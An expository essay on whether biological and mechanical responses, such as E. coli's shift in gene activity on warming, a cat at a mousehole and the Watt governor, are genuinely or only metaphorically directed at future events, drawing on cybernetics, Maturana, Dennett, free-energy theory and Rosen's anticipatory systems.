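# Genuine and Metaphorical Anticipation: When a System's Response Is Directed at the Future

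## What it means for a response to be directed at the future

Anticipation, in the broad sense common to biology, psychology and engineering, is a response that suits an event that has not happened yet. Trees drop their leaves before the hard frosts, and photosynthetic bacteria prepare for light before sunrise. People disagree about whether the tree or the bacterium is itself directed at the coming event, or whether an observer who knows what usually comes next reads that direction into a response that past causes fully explain.

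The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a good first case because few people suppose that it thinks about its future. When a mammal swallows the bacterium, its surroundings warm almost at once, from below 30 °C to 37 °C. Oxygen falls only later, as the cell travels down into the gut. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, separated the two changes by warming cells from 25 °C to 37 °C in a vessel while keeping oxygen high. The cells still turned down the genes for respiring with oxygen and turned up the genes for an enzyme that works best when oxygen is scarce. This looks like a mistake in the oxygen-rich vessel, but it would prepare the cells for the low oxygen of a gut.

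Every case in this subject has the same three parts: a cue (the warming), a response (the change in gene activity) and a later event (the fall in oxygen). The event usually follows the cue, and the system responds between the two, in a way that benefits it only if the event comes. A cell that gives up aerobic respiration while oxygen is plentiful loses a good source of energy, but if the oxygen then falls, the cell has already begun to adapt.

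### Why the later event cannot explain the response

Saying that the cell shuts down aerobic respiration because oxygen is about to fall, if taken literally, makes a later event the cause of an earlier one, and causes come before their effects. Teleology, the explanation of things by the ends they serve, has long raised the same worry. Capraru, who defends a naturalistic account of biological function, grants that explaining means by goals has put off many naturalists, partly because it seems to need the future to cause the past. In *From Teleology to Backward Causation*, Poręba (2024) argues that the various meanings of teleology do depend on the concept of backward causation.

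The later event may never happen, which is probably a harder problem than the order in time. In the warmed vessel, oxygen was not going to fall. A later study of the same temperature shift, *A Shift to Human Body Temperature (37°C) Rapidly Reprograms Multiple Adaptive Responses* (2021), followed the cells for longer. Within the first hour they repressed their genes for aerobic respiration. Four hours after the shift, gene activity was moving back towards aerobic metabolism, apparently in response to the cells' actual conditions. So a response can start and fade without the event that would have made it worthwhile. Even if backward causation were possible, it could not explain such a response, because an event that never occurs cannot cause anything.

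In his 1959 paper "Thoughts on Teleology", the American philosopher Israel Scheffler pressed what is now known as the problem of the missing goal-object. He was criticising accounts of purpose that came from, or were close to, cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had proposed in 1943 that in goal-seeking behaviour "signals from the goal" keep the system on course. This works for a heat-seeking missile with an aircraft in front of it, but not for a cat crouching at an empty mousehole. The cat is surely waiting for a mouse, yet no mouse is there to give off signals. If "directed at a mouse" described a relation between the cat and a particular mouse, that mouse would have to exist. So whatever makes the crouch mouse-directed must be present even when there is no mouse.

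As Tugby (2024) explains in *The property of goal-directedness*, later cybernetic theorists looked for goal-directedness in the pattern of behaviour. On their account, a system is goal-directed if its behaviour is *plastic* (it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes) and *persistent* (it makes up for disturbances along the way). Observers establish both by watching the system succeed, so the account has trouble with behaviour that rarely or never succeeds. In a 1963 book, Scheffler considered dropping the demand for success, but this leads to what he called the difficulty of multiple goals. A cat crouching at a hole from which nothing emerges behaves just as it would if it were after a bird, so its behaviour does not settle which goal it has.

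The obvious repair is to appeal to what would have happened, for example that the cat would have gone for a mouse if one had appeared. Tugby thinks that the most straightforward versions of this repair either meet counterexamples or become empty, and he takes this failure as a reason to explore whether goal-directedness is a real property that can't be reduced to patterns of movement. In his book *Teleology* (2024), he goes further and argues that goal-directedness rests on powers that are themselves directed at their outcomes.

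Scheffler's second difficulty is more serious for the bacterium than for the cat. *A Shift to Human Body Temperature (37°C) Rapidly Reprograms Multiple Adaptive Responses* reports that the same warming that represses aerobic respiration also raises the activity of genes for resisting acid. Since the digestive tract is short of oxygen and acidic in places, the response as a whole could be directed at low oxygen, at acid, or at arrival in a host. The what-if test helps less here because the bacterium does not affect whether the oxygen in the gut falls, whereas a cat's pouncing helps to bring about the capture of the mouse. It may well be true that the cell would have been better prepared if the oxygen had fallen, but the same may be true of acid.

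### Two senses of "final cause"

If the future event cannot explain the response, something earlier must. Ernst von Glasersfeld, a constructivist philosopher (constructivists hold that people build knowledge from experience and do not copy it from an independent world), thought that much of the quarrel over teleology came from missing this. Aristotle's "final cause" is the purpose for which a thing is done, as when a man walks for the sake of his health. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (von Glasersfeld, 1990) argues that the phrase covers two quite different notions.

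In one notion, a future end acts on the present. This is the notion in Aristotle's picture of a whole world drawn towards what is best. Nobody has experienced that final state or any series of steps that led to it, so nobody can name a known cause and effect through which it might act on the present. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel had this notion in mind when he called the belief that future events are "active agents in their own realization" a kind of superstition, and von Glasersfeld agrees that science has no use for it.

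The other notion is more ordinary. Someone goes jogging for her health. In her experience, jogging has led to better health, and she has come to believe that it improves health. She recalls this connection, expects it to hold again, and that thought prompts her to run. All the causes of her run occur before or during it. Her belief is about the future, but it is a present state formed in the ordinary way from past experience. Only the first notion conflicts with science, and von Glasersfeld complains that the behaviourists, psychologists who wanted to avoid talk of minds, rejected both.

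The jogger's case also avoids the problem of the missing goal-object. If she breaks an ankle in the first week and her health gets worse, the explanation of why she ran still holds, because it never relied on her health improving. The same is true of von Glasersfeld's example of a prisoner who plots to escape. His idea of life outside is made up of things he knows or dreams of, and it guides his digging whether or not he ever gets out.

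On this account, the bacterium's response needs no cause in the future, since warmth and inherited genetic wiring are both in place before it begins. But this does not show that the bacterium anticipates anything, and von Glasersfeld would not have accepted that conclusion on these grounds. He argues that in evolution, "what works" is simply what survives. The organisms learn nothing from the past, and an outside observer who describes the process as a kind of inductive learning is using a misleading metaphor. Von Glasersfeld does think that a rat that learns in its own lifetime to avoid an electric shock performs a sort of induction, conscious or not, because something in the rat sorts the actions that worked from those that did not.

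An individual *E. coli* cell may never have been inside a gut, but its ancestors were, and those that happened to have the right wiring presumably left more descendants. The bacterium therefore falls between von Glasersfeld's two notions, because its response is caused neither by a future event nor by its own experience. A good part of the disagreement in this field is about whether an ancestral past can make a response directed at the future, as a remembered past does for the jogger.

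### Reaction, anticipation and aboutness

A *reaction* is a response to a change that suits that same change, as when a cell stops aerobic respiration after the oxygen has gone. *Anticipation* is a response to a cue that suits a different, later event, as when the cell stops aerobic respiration on being warmed, before the oxygen has gone. *Biological Prescience* (2021), a review of such processes in organisms, makes much the same distinction. It adds that there would be nothing to anticipate in an unchanging environment, and that preparation is useful where one change reliably signals another, especially if the organism is slow to start responding.

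Every anticipating system also reacts, because it can respond only to a cue it has already received. The warmed bacterium, for example, responds because warmth sets it off. A past trigger therefore does not rule out anticipation. *The cognitive cell* (Lyon, 2015) describes growing evidence that bacteria are "dynamic predictors" and do more than respond to past stimuli. That may be right about what the responses are good for, but it would be false about what triggers them.

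So far, "anticipation" has been a neutral label for the pattern. In *genuine anticipation*, something about the system itself makes the response directed at the later event, regardless of who describes it. In *metaphorical anticipation*, the response counts as directed at the event only in the description of an observer who knows what usually follows.

Directedness of this kind has a name in philosophy, *intentionality*: the property of being about or directed at something, which may be absent or may never exist. (The word has no special connection with intending to do something.) A child's fear of a monster under the bed is about a monster, though there is none. This is the feature that the cat at the empty hole seemed to have and that no relation to an actual mouse could supply. Philosophers commonly separate three forms:

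- Original intentionality is aboutness that a thing has by itself. A walker's expectation of rain is about rain, whether or not anybody else knows of it.
- Derived intentionality is aboutness that a thing owes to its users or makers. A cloud symbol on a weather map is about rain because people have agreed to use it that way.
- As-if intentionality is aboutness that a thing is only spoken of as having. "The river is trying to reach the sea" tells us about the slope of the land, and nothing in the river is about the sea.

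If the definitions are taken literally, genuine anticipation requires original direction at the future, meaning direction that the system has by itself. A device whose direction comes from its designer does not meet this requirement, although describing it as directed at the future is more than a figure of speech.

The choice between these descriptions affects whether a response can count as mistaken. Barandiaran and Rama point out in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness* that nobody calls a planet's movement faulty, while it seems proper to say that a trait is not working or that someone is mistaken. If the response of the bacterium in the warm, well-aired vessel was about low oxygen, the cell got something wrong. If it was only a reaction to warmth, gene activity changed when warmth came, and the only expectation that failed was that of the observer, who expected a gut. An account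 of genuine anticipation has to explain what makes it true that the response was about low oxygen, without relying on the observer's knowledge of guts.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

In *The many aspects of anticipation*, Poli (2010) complains that the literature leaves the distinction between anticipation as an observed phenomenon and the make-up a system needs in order to anticipate implicit. It helps to divide the topic a little further, into questions about a response's timing, its origin and what it is about.

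A clock and a record of the system's behaviour will show whether a response comes before the event. But timing alone doesn't show much about whether the response is directed at the future. A wooden door may swell in the damp air that comes before rain without anticipating the rain.

The question of origin is whether the response exists because the event usually follows the cue. The door's response does not, since the wood would swell in damp air even if rain never followed. For *E. coli* the answer is probably yes. Tagkopoulos and colleagues found that the coupling between warmth and low-oxygen genes weakened when they bred the bacteria in conditions that reversed the usual pattern. This is evidence against a fixed biochemical link, though they concede that some other, unknown regularity in the wild might have produced the coupling. The question of origin is about past causes, so we can answer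 it without deciding whether the cell is directed at anything.

The question of aboutness is whether the response is about the event for the system. Answering yes to the question of origin does not obviously mean answering yes to this one, which is von Glasersfeld's point about evolution. Nor does aboutness require that sort of origin. The engineers who planned the first Moon landing were preparing for something that had never happened, but their preparations were still about a Moon landing. Much of the confusion in this subject comes from treating evidence on timing or origin, which experiments can supply, as if it settled aboutness.

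Five answers to the question of aboutness are in play:

- The direction lies in the observer's description, and a full account of the system would mention only past causes and present states.
- A response is about a later event when a predictive model guides it, meaning a part or organisation of the system whose states correspond to later states of something else.
- A response is about a later event when the system has it because similar responses paid off in the past, when that kind of event followed.
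- Only a system whose activity helps to keep up the conditions of its own existence can anticipate in its own right, because only for such a system does it matter whether the event comes.
- A system anticipates only if it represents the future outcome itself and acts in the light of that representation.

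## The view that anticipation lies in the observer's description

If the observer supplies the direction, she needs a rule for when to supply it, since few people would say that a falling brick is trying to reach the ground. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, offered a rule based only on outward behaviour. The observer records an object's inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and ignores its internal structure.

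According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that had to forecast from tracking data where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. That problem seems to have shaped what counts as prediction in the paper.

### Judging purpose from the outside

The classification repeatedly divides behaviour. Behaviour is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy for it. A thrown object is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which steers using energy that stays in the air around it.

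Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A clock does not behave purposefully, although somebody designed it for a purpose, because its movement has no final condition. A roulette wheel does not behave purposefully either, but a torpedo that seeks its target does.

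Purposeful behaviour is *teleological*, in the paper's restricted sense, if negative feedback controls it, so that signals from the goal reduce the remaining error while the behaviour is still going on. The torpedo's behaviour meets this condition too, but a snake's strike at a frog does not, because it ends before signals from the frog could reach the snake's muscles.

Teleological behaviour may also be *predictive*. An amoeba merely follows whatever it is reacting to, and a bloodhound merely follows a trail, because it can judge distance by smell but not movement over time. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Rosenblueth and colleagues rank such predictions by order. The cat has to predict only the mouse's path, while someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

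The warmed *E. coli* does not count as a predictor in this scheme because it neither extrapolates a path nor receives signals from the low oxygen that may lie ahead. Prediction here means extrapolating a motion already under way, as an anti-aircraft gun must. The scheme has no class for the ability to take one kind of event as a sign of a quite different kind.

Rosenblueth and colleagues, whose paper founded the outside view, also relied less on the observer's interpretation than their definition suggests. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, and they based the idea of purpose on voluntary action, where they called purpose "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact". They argued that when we lift a glass of water to the mouth, we select the goal and the muscles follow. They also described some machines as intrinsically purposeful.

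The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the 1943 definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He pointed out that a perfectly static object "behaves" under the definition of behavior as long as other things move around it. He also noted that the definition of a goal depends on "correlation", a term that appears only once and without explanation. He took it to mean that two things stand in some mutual relationship, a reading so loose that goals are everywhere. For example, a candle supplies its own energy and may happen to burn out just as a clock strikes midnight. Its burning out is then a final condition that correlates in time with another event, so an observer who chooses it as the end state can interpret the candle as directed to going out at midnight. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly bringing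 in human purposes.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to him the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that he seemed to "emphatically object" to almost everything in their earlier paper. One of their examples, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, is a car following a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They thought it should make no important difference to the analysis whether a human being drove the car or mechanical sense organs and controls guided it, because purpose has to be recognisable in the act if science is to use the notion.

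This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only a human driver could make the pursuit purposeful, but a weaker one to Taylor, who asked what entitles the observer to pick one end state over another. Interference reveals the difference between the car and the candle. If the man dodges to the left, the car turns left, but if the clock strikes five minutes early, the candle burns no faster. An observer who can interfere as well as watch is therefore much less free to choose the goal than Taylor's objection suggests.

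The control theorist William Powers used this sort of test against the idea that purpose is relative to an observer. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) argued that a natural control system is built around the effects of its actions on its own inputs, regardless of any purposes an observer has in mind. The investigator guesses which input the system controls, disturbs that input and checks whether the system cancels the disturbance. A system may control something other than what its user wants. A thermostat's owner wants a warm living room, but the thermostat controls only the temperature at its own sensor, so a hot lamp next to the sensor will leave the room cold.

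The test is much less useful for identifying anticipation, because a controlled input is something in the present. The bacterium's response to warmth does not keep the surrounding oxygen at any particular level, so disturbing the oxygen could not reveal that low oxygen is its goal.

A more recent criticism, made by Nahas (2025) in *Organisms as Agents*, is that the cybernetic account never makes clear how the purposes of organisms, which seem to be their own, differ from those that an artefact gets from its maker or user. A cat and a torpedo both pass its test for purpose. Someone who locates purpose in the observer's description can accept this, since on that view there may be no further fact about whose goal it is. Anyone who wants to know whether a response is directed at the future for the system itself still needs to explain the difference.

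### What the observer sees and the organism does not

The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana gave the observer a much larger role. *Biology of Cognition* (Maturana, 1970) starts from the statement "Anything said is said by an observer." The observer sees an organism and its surroundings at the same time, can interact with each separately, and can therefore relate one to the other. The organism cannot do this. Maturana uses *niche* to mean all the classes of interaction that an organism can enter into. The observer sees the niche as part of a larger environment, but for the organism it is the whole of reality.

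Maturana adds that interactions an organism cannot tell apart may be different for an observer. For the warmed *E. coli*, warming in a gut and warming in a laboratory vessel are presumably the same interaction, but the biologist knows that low oxygen follows only the first. Saying that the cell anticipates would then credit it with a link between warmth and the later fall in oxygen that, at the moment of warming, only she can see.

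Maturana's remarks on time go further. In the version of his essay in Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, he writes that the nervous system always works in the present and that "past, future and time exist only for the observer". On his account, a nerve cell's history can explain to an observer how the cell came to work as it does, but not how it works now. In the book's introduction, he also recalls deciding that any attempt to characterise living systems by purpose or function was "doomed to fail". Taken literally, these remarks imply that no organism is directed at the future, except perhaps one that is also an observer.

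Yet the same essay attributes predictions to living systems. For Maturana, a living system has a circular organisation, in which the components produce and maintain the organisation that produces them. The system cycles through the same internal states, and each state requires certain conditions before the system can move to the next. So the organisation "implies the prediction that an interaction that took place once will take place again". If the interaction does not recur, the system disintegrates; if it does, the system survives and "enters into a new prediction". These predictions are about classes of interaction, not particular events. Maturana concludes that living systems, including organisms without a nervous system, are "inferential systems".

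This passage can be read in at least two ways. On the first reading, the word "implies" suggests that someone other than the system makes the prediction. The design of a bridge implies that loads will stay below a certain limit, but the engineer draws that conclusion. This reading agrees with the remarks about time. On the second reading, the passage is an early statement of the view that self-maintaining systems anticipate in their own right. Whether a system disintegrates does not seem to depend on how it is described, and a system that will fall apart unless something recurs has a stake in its recurring that a bridge design does not have. Maturana's text doesn't settle which reading is right, and he complicates the second by saying that a living system keeps its identity only "with respect to the observer".

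Even the second reading may not cover the bacterium's response to warmth. The cells that prepared for low oxygen in a well-aired vessel did not disintegrate when oxygen didn't fall. The predictions Maturana describes concern conditions a system cannot do without, and a fall in oxygen after warming doesn't appear to be one of them.

### Patterns that an observer can miss

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett's version of the view leaves the observer much less freedom. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone taking the *physical stance* reasons from its make-up and the laws of physics. Someone taking the *design stance* assumes that it will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its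 situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires just is being a system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively from the intentional stance.

To show that this doesn't make beliefs subjective, he imagines Martians who can predict human movements particle by particle. One of them competes with an Earthling to predict what will follow a telephone call. Mrs Gardner, on the phone to her husband, learns that he is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour and asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon pull up and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only after an enormous calculation, and the Earthling's success without one looks like magic to him. A huge number of different particle movements (another route, another shop) would have led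 to the same arrival, and the Martian misses this regularity, which exists whether or not he notices it.

Dennett's paper "Real Patterns" (1991) makes the point more exact. A pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, even if that description gets some bits wrong and nobody has thought of it yet. His main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid whose squares switch on and off by a simple rule. A small shape called a glider moves across the grid. Someone who describes the grid in terms of gliders can predict what will happen with far less work than someone who computes every square, but may be wrong when something else hits a glider.

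On this account the observer chooses whether to adopt the stance, but how well it predicts the system's behaviour does not depend on her choice. Still, Dennett allows that two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour, each a compact description with its own errors, and he thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right.

Fictionalism about a subject accepts statements about it as useful fictions and not as literal truths. Vidunas (2021), in *Fictionalism of Anticipation*, attributes the fictions to the anticipating being, not to an observer such as a biologist who says that a bacterium "expects low oxygen". The being acts out an implicit script of what could happen in the right conditions. An acorn, for example, anticipates conditions in which it can use its nutrients and DNA, though nothing guarantees that it will become an oak. Robert Rosen defines an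 anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself and its environment. Vidunas prefers his own account because he thinks such a model would normally require a brain. He also finds primitive anticipation closer to prejudice than to careful inference. The proposal copes well with anticipated events that never happen, since a fiction need not come true. But a script is already about something, and it is hard to see what makes an acorn's readiness a script about favourable conditions and not just chemistry that depends on them.

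### The "predictions" of a steam governor

The Watt governor shows how simple a device may be and still be described as predicting. A steam engine speeds up when its load drops or its steam pressure rises. The governor, which James Watt adapted for steam engines in the late eighteenth century, limits these changes in speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. As the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage then narrows the steam valve, which slows the engine.

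For arms of length *l* on a spindle turning at Ω radians per second, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical where

cos θ = *g* / (*l* Ω²)

and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With half-metre arms and 60 turns a minute, the angle is about 60 degrees. At 66 turns a minute it is about 66 degrees. The angle therefore follows the speed, but no part of the device measures the speed, compares it with a target and calculates a correction. That is why the philosopher Tim van Gelder, in "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995), made the governor his chief example of control without representation.

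Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the Eye of the Beholder*, nevertheless described the governor as a device that makes predictions. They found a *generative model* of the steam engine for the governor, a probabilistic account of how the engine produces what the governor senses. From this they derived equations in which "perception" and "action" both reduce the error of the governor's predictions.

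A simplified calculation shows why this is possible. Write θ\* for the angle at which the arms would settle at the engine's current speed. If friction damps the arms heavily and they are already close to θ\*, they move according to

dθ/d*t* = −*k* (θ − θ\*)

where *k* is a positive constant. This is the same as saying that θ moves downhill on the quantity *E* = ½*k*(θ − θ\*)². Now call θ the governor's estimate, θ\* the evidence and the gap between them the prediction error. The governor has become a device that revises its estimate so as to reduce its squared prediction error, although only the labels have changed. A cup of coffee cooling to room temperature obeys an equation of the same form, so the coffee could have a prediction error too.

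Baltieri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They suggested that such generative models are implicit descriptions for an observer and need not be representations inside the system. If virtually any system allows such a description, giving one explains little about cognition, though they still valued the mathematics as a modelling tool.

The governor doesn't anticipate even in the neutral sense of responding before the event, because it narrows the valve after the engine has sped up. Its "prediction" concerns what it should be sensing now, and much confusion comes from taking the word to refer to later events. A governor that narrowed the valve when a worker reached for the lever that disconnects the load would at least respond before the engine sped up.

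### Whether free-energy predictions are literal

The governor matters because it tests a much more ambitious theory, the free-energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Roughly, the principle is that anything which stays distinct from its surroundings over time will behave as if it were inferring the causes of what it senses. Let *s* be the system's sensory state, *x* the outside causes of that state, and *q*(*x*) the probabilities that the system's internal states encode. The free energy is

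*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*[*q*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x*|*s*)]

The term −ln *p*(*s*) is the *surprise*, which is large when the sensory state is improbable under the model *p*. *D* measures how far *q* is from the model's probabilities given *s*. Since *D* is never negative, *F* is never smaller than the surprise. A system can lower *F* by bringing *q* closer to those probabilities, or by acting so that it senses something less surprising.

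The dispute is over who has the model *p*. On a literal reading, the system has it. Jakob Hohwy's *The Predictive Mind* (2013) presents the brain in roughly this way, as an organ that tests hypotheses against its sensory input. On an instrumental reading, the scientist has *p* and *q* and uses them to describe the system, much as a meteorologist describes a storm with equations that the storm does not solve. Bruineberg, Dołęga, Dewhurst and Baltieri (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, distinguish inference *with* a model, which scientists carry out, from inference *within* a model, which the modelled system would carry out. They argue that the formalism alone does not justify moving from the first to the second.

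That seems right. The same equations can describe a brain and a governor, so the claim that the brain literally makes predictions has to rest on evidence about what happens inside it. Signals in nerve cells that behave like prediction errors might count as such evidence, but they would not support the same claim about the governor.

### Beliefs for every successful regulator

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci (2025) prove a theorem about this freedom of description. They revisit Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Devices that regulate well without any apparent model seemed to contradict this claim. Virgo and colleagues prove instead that whenever a system succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and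 updating them as sensory input arrives.

The idea can be shown with sets of possibilities. Let *m* be the regulator's internal state and *e* the state of its environment. Some pairs (*m*, *e*) are acceptable, such as those in which the engine's speed is within limits. Regulation succeeds if there is a set *R* of acceptable pairs that regulator and environment never leave once they are in it. Now define

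*B*(*m*) = all states *e* for which (*m*, *e*) is in *R*

and read *B*(*m*) as the environmental states that the regulator, when in state *m*, believes possible.

Suppose a signal arrives and the regulator moves to state *m*′. Take any environmental state in *B*(*m*) that could have produced the signal, and let it develop under the regulator's action into *e*′. The pair (*m*′, *e*′) must be in *R*, because nothing leaves *R*, so *e*′ is in *B*(*m*′). The new belief therefore includes every state that is possible given the old belief, the signal and the action, as a consistent believer's should. The argument relies on the regulator's success but not on how it works internally.

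Virgo and colleagues state explicitly that the observer is essential here and that the models are imposed from outside. They deal with apparent counterexamples by noting that a model may be trivial. For example, a wedge that holds a door open has, for these purposes, a single internal state, so its one "belief", that the door is somewhere in the acceptable range, never changes.

Anticipation raises a further complication, because the content of the beliefs depends on which environment the observer includes in the description. Suppose she models the bacterium in a gut, where warmth signals that oxygen will soon be low. If the cell regulates successfully there, its warmed state counts as a belief that includes the coming fall in oxygen. If she models it in a well-aired vessel, the same internal state cannot count as that belief, because oxygen does not fall in that environment. The theorem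 guarantees an interpretation for each environment in which the regulation succeeds, but it does not determine which environment the cell is "really" concerned with.

### Whether some interpretations fit better than others

Some interpretations can still be better than others. Dennett asks why we shouldn't treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He rejects this interpretation because, although it correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, it gives us no predictions that we didn't already have. Attributing a prediction error to the coffee or a belief about the door to the wedge fails for the same reason.

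Describing the warmed *E. coli* as expecting low oxygen is only a little more useful. This description predicts that warming will turn down the genes for respiring with oxygen, but so does "warmth turns these genes down", which is simpler and doesn't mention guts. Talk of expectation is useful mainly for predicting changes over generations. It might lead someone to guess that breeding the bacteria under a reversed pattern of temperature and oxygen would weaken the response, as Tagkopoulos and colleagues found. But that guess is about a breeding population, not about what any single cell expects.

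By contrast, a rustle, a smell or a glimpse of a tail may each bring a cat to a mousehole, where it may crouch, reach in with a paw or move to another exit. A list with a separate rule for every cue and movement would be long, and it might not include the next cue. The description "it is after a mouse" is short and covers cases that nobody has listed. It therefore seems reasonable to include the later event in the description when many different cues and responses have little in common except that event.

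Fit of this kind comes in degrees, and the bacterium may fit better if biologists find that several unrelated signs of an approaching gut trigger flexible preparations for it. But where the fit is good, the word "metaphorical" seems wrong, because the pattern in the cat's behaviour would exist even if nobody were watching. Dennett's version of the view therefore treats the cat's behaviour as close to genuine anticipation and the governor's as clearly metaphorical.

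### Who describes the observer?

The biologist attributes anticipation to the cell because she expects oxygen to fall after warming, and her expectation is directed at a later event. If all anticipation lay in an observer's description, her expectation would need a second observer to describe it, the second observer's anticipation would need a third, and so on, so nothing would ever be directed at the future.

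The simplest way to avoid this problem is to exempt people from the view. Rosenblueth and colleagues did something like this when they called the purpose of voluntary acts a physiological fact. The position is respectable, but it reduces the view to a claim about bacteria, governors and anything else that lacks what people have. It also leaves open what that is, and so how many other animals have it.

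Maturana's followers have preferred a circular account to a regress. In *Distinguishing the Observer*, von Glasersfeld (1990) interprets him as holding that observers bring themselves into being by distinguishing themselves, in their own experience, as the ones who make distinctions. Observers' expectations, like the jogger's, are past experience projected forward. The German neurobiologist Gerhard Roth objected that Maturana can't both derive a theory of living systems from the observer and derive the observer from an objective account of living systems. Von Glasersfeld replied that a circle has no beginning. He compared the theory to a walk over a glacier in thick fog, where the walker finds after some hours that he is treading in his own footsteps.

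That reply may work for the foundations of knowledge, but it is much less convincing for anticipation. To distinguish oneself as an observer is already to have a thought about something, so the circular account assumes the aboutness it needs to explain. Von Glasersfeld partly concedes this when he writes that Maturana supplies the ladder a consciousness must climb to become an observer, but says nothing about where that consciousness comes from.

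Dennett has a better reply, because he doesn't need anyone to carry out the interpretation. It is enough that the intentional stance *would* predict the biologist's behaviour if somebody adopted it, so her expectations can be as real as the cat's without a second observer. This stops the regress. But if the pattern would exist with nobody to describe it, the observer is no longer what makes a response directed at the future, and we have to ask what about some systems gives their behaviour this pattern.

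## The view that a system anticipates by using a predictive model

The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen attributed the difference to a model inside the system. In *Anticipatory Systems* (1985), he defined an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself, its environment or both, and changes its present state according to what the model predicts about the future. One of his examples was a walker who sees a bear on the path ahead and leaves. Rosen thought that the sight of the bear only partly explained why she leaves, because she also uses a model to predict the unpleasant consequences of meeting it and acts on that prediction.

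As with the jogger, the explanation doesn't require the later event to happen. If the bear is a cardboard cut-out, the walker still leaves because her model predicted an attack, and her mistake is simply that the prediction was false.

Rosen's definition requires correspondence, a head start and use. Correspondence means that the model's states follow one another in the same order as the states they stand for. If meeting a bear tends to lead to injury, the internal state that corresponds to the bear must lead to the one that corresponds to injury. The match can be very rough, and it need not involve anything like a picture or a sentence.

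Rosen described a predictive model as getting ahead of the system it models by running faster. A weather simulation that takes two days to work out tomorrow's weather may be accurate, but its forecast comes too late to use. A model can also get ahead without running faster. Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, keep time with a cycle of chemical changes in a protein called KaiC. The cycle takes about a day, so it runs no faster than the alternation of light and dark, but the cell prepares for dawn by switching on genes at a stage of the cycle that comes before dawn.

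A system uses a model when it changes its present state because of the model's output. In 2005, Japanese researchers got the KaiC cycle running in a test tube with two other proteins and a supply of chemical energy. The cycle takes roughly a day, but the mixture does not anticipate anything on Rosen's definition, because there is no cell to act on the timing.

### Feedback and feedforward

A thermostat works by *feedback*, in which an error triggers a correction. The heating comes on because the room has become too cold. In *feedforward*, the system acts on a sign that an error is coming. A heating system with an outdoor sensor can warm the radiators when a cold front arrives, while the rooms are still comfortable.

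A small calculation shows what each method can and can't do. Let *x* be the number of degrees by which the room is above its target, *d* the effect of the weather and *u* the effect of the heater, with

d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *d* + *u*

Under feedback, the heater responds to the error, so *u* = −*Kx* for some positive constant *K*. The room settles when d*x*/d*t* = 0, which gives *x* = *d*/(1 + *K*). If the weather alone would leave the room 5 degrees too cold (*d* = −5) and *K* = 4, the room stays 1 degree too cold. The heater can't remove the whole error because it runs only while there is one. Engineers can remove the remaining error by making the heater respond to accumulated error as well, but the room still has to cool before the heater responds.

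Under feedforward, the heater responds to a prediction *p* of the weather's effect, so *u* = −*p* and the room settles at *x* = *d* − *p*. If the prediction is correct and well timed, there is never any error. But if the system predicts −5 and the cold front turns away, the room ends up 5 degrees too warm, and the rule does not correct the error.

For that reason, many practical systems combine feedforward and feedback, and *E. coli* may do so too. Its response in the well-aired vessel was a kind of error that only feedforward can produce, but its later drift back towards aerobic metabolism looks more like feedback.

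Rosen found feedforward inside cells too. In a chain of chemical reactions, the starting substance may speed up the enzyme that carries out a much later step. A rise in the starting substance is soon followed by a rise in a later one, and the enzyme is ready when that happens. Rosen took the present amount of the starting substance to be a prediction of the later amount of the other. This model is so simple that the word "model" may mean no more here than "a useful link".

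### How a cell could carry a model

The philosopher Matthew Sims follows Rosen in holding that all anticipatory behaviour needs a model. In 2023 he published a schema that shows how little machinery this might take. Suppose that sensory state S1 regularly comes before sensory state S2, and that the organism has internal states M1 and M2. The schema then works as follows:

1. An outside cue produces S1.
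2. S1 triggers M1.
3. M1 triggers M2, before outside events have produced S2.
4. M2 produces behaviour that suits S2.
5. S2 arrives, or fails to.

For *E. coli*, S1 would be warming and S2 low oxygen. M1 might be the product of a gene that responds to heat, and M2 a product that low oxygen would normally bring on by itself. (The real wiring may well be different.)

Sims also explains how an organism could acquire such a model. In the ancestors, M2 appears only when S2 does, so they merely react. Then a mutation allows M1 to trigger M2, whose product speeds up its own production and so builds up quickly. If cells with the mutation survive better, it spreads. Other routes he considers include inherited chemical marks on genes and learning by association.

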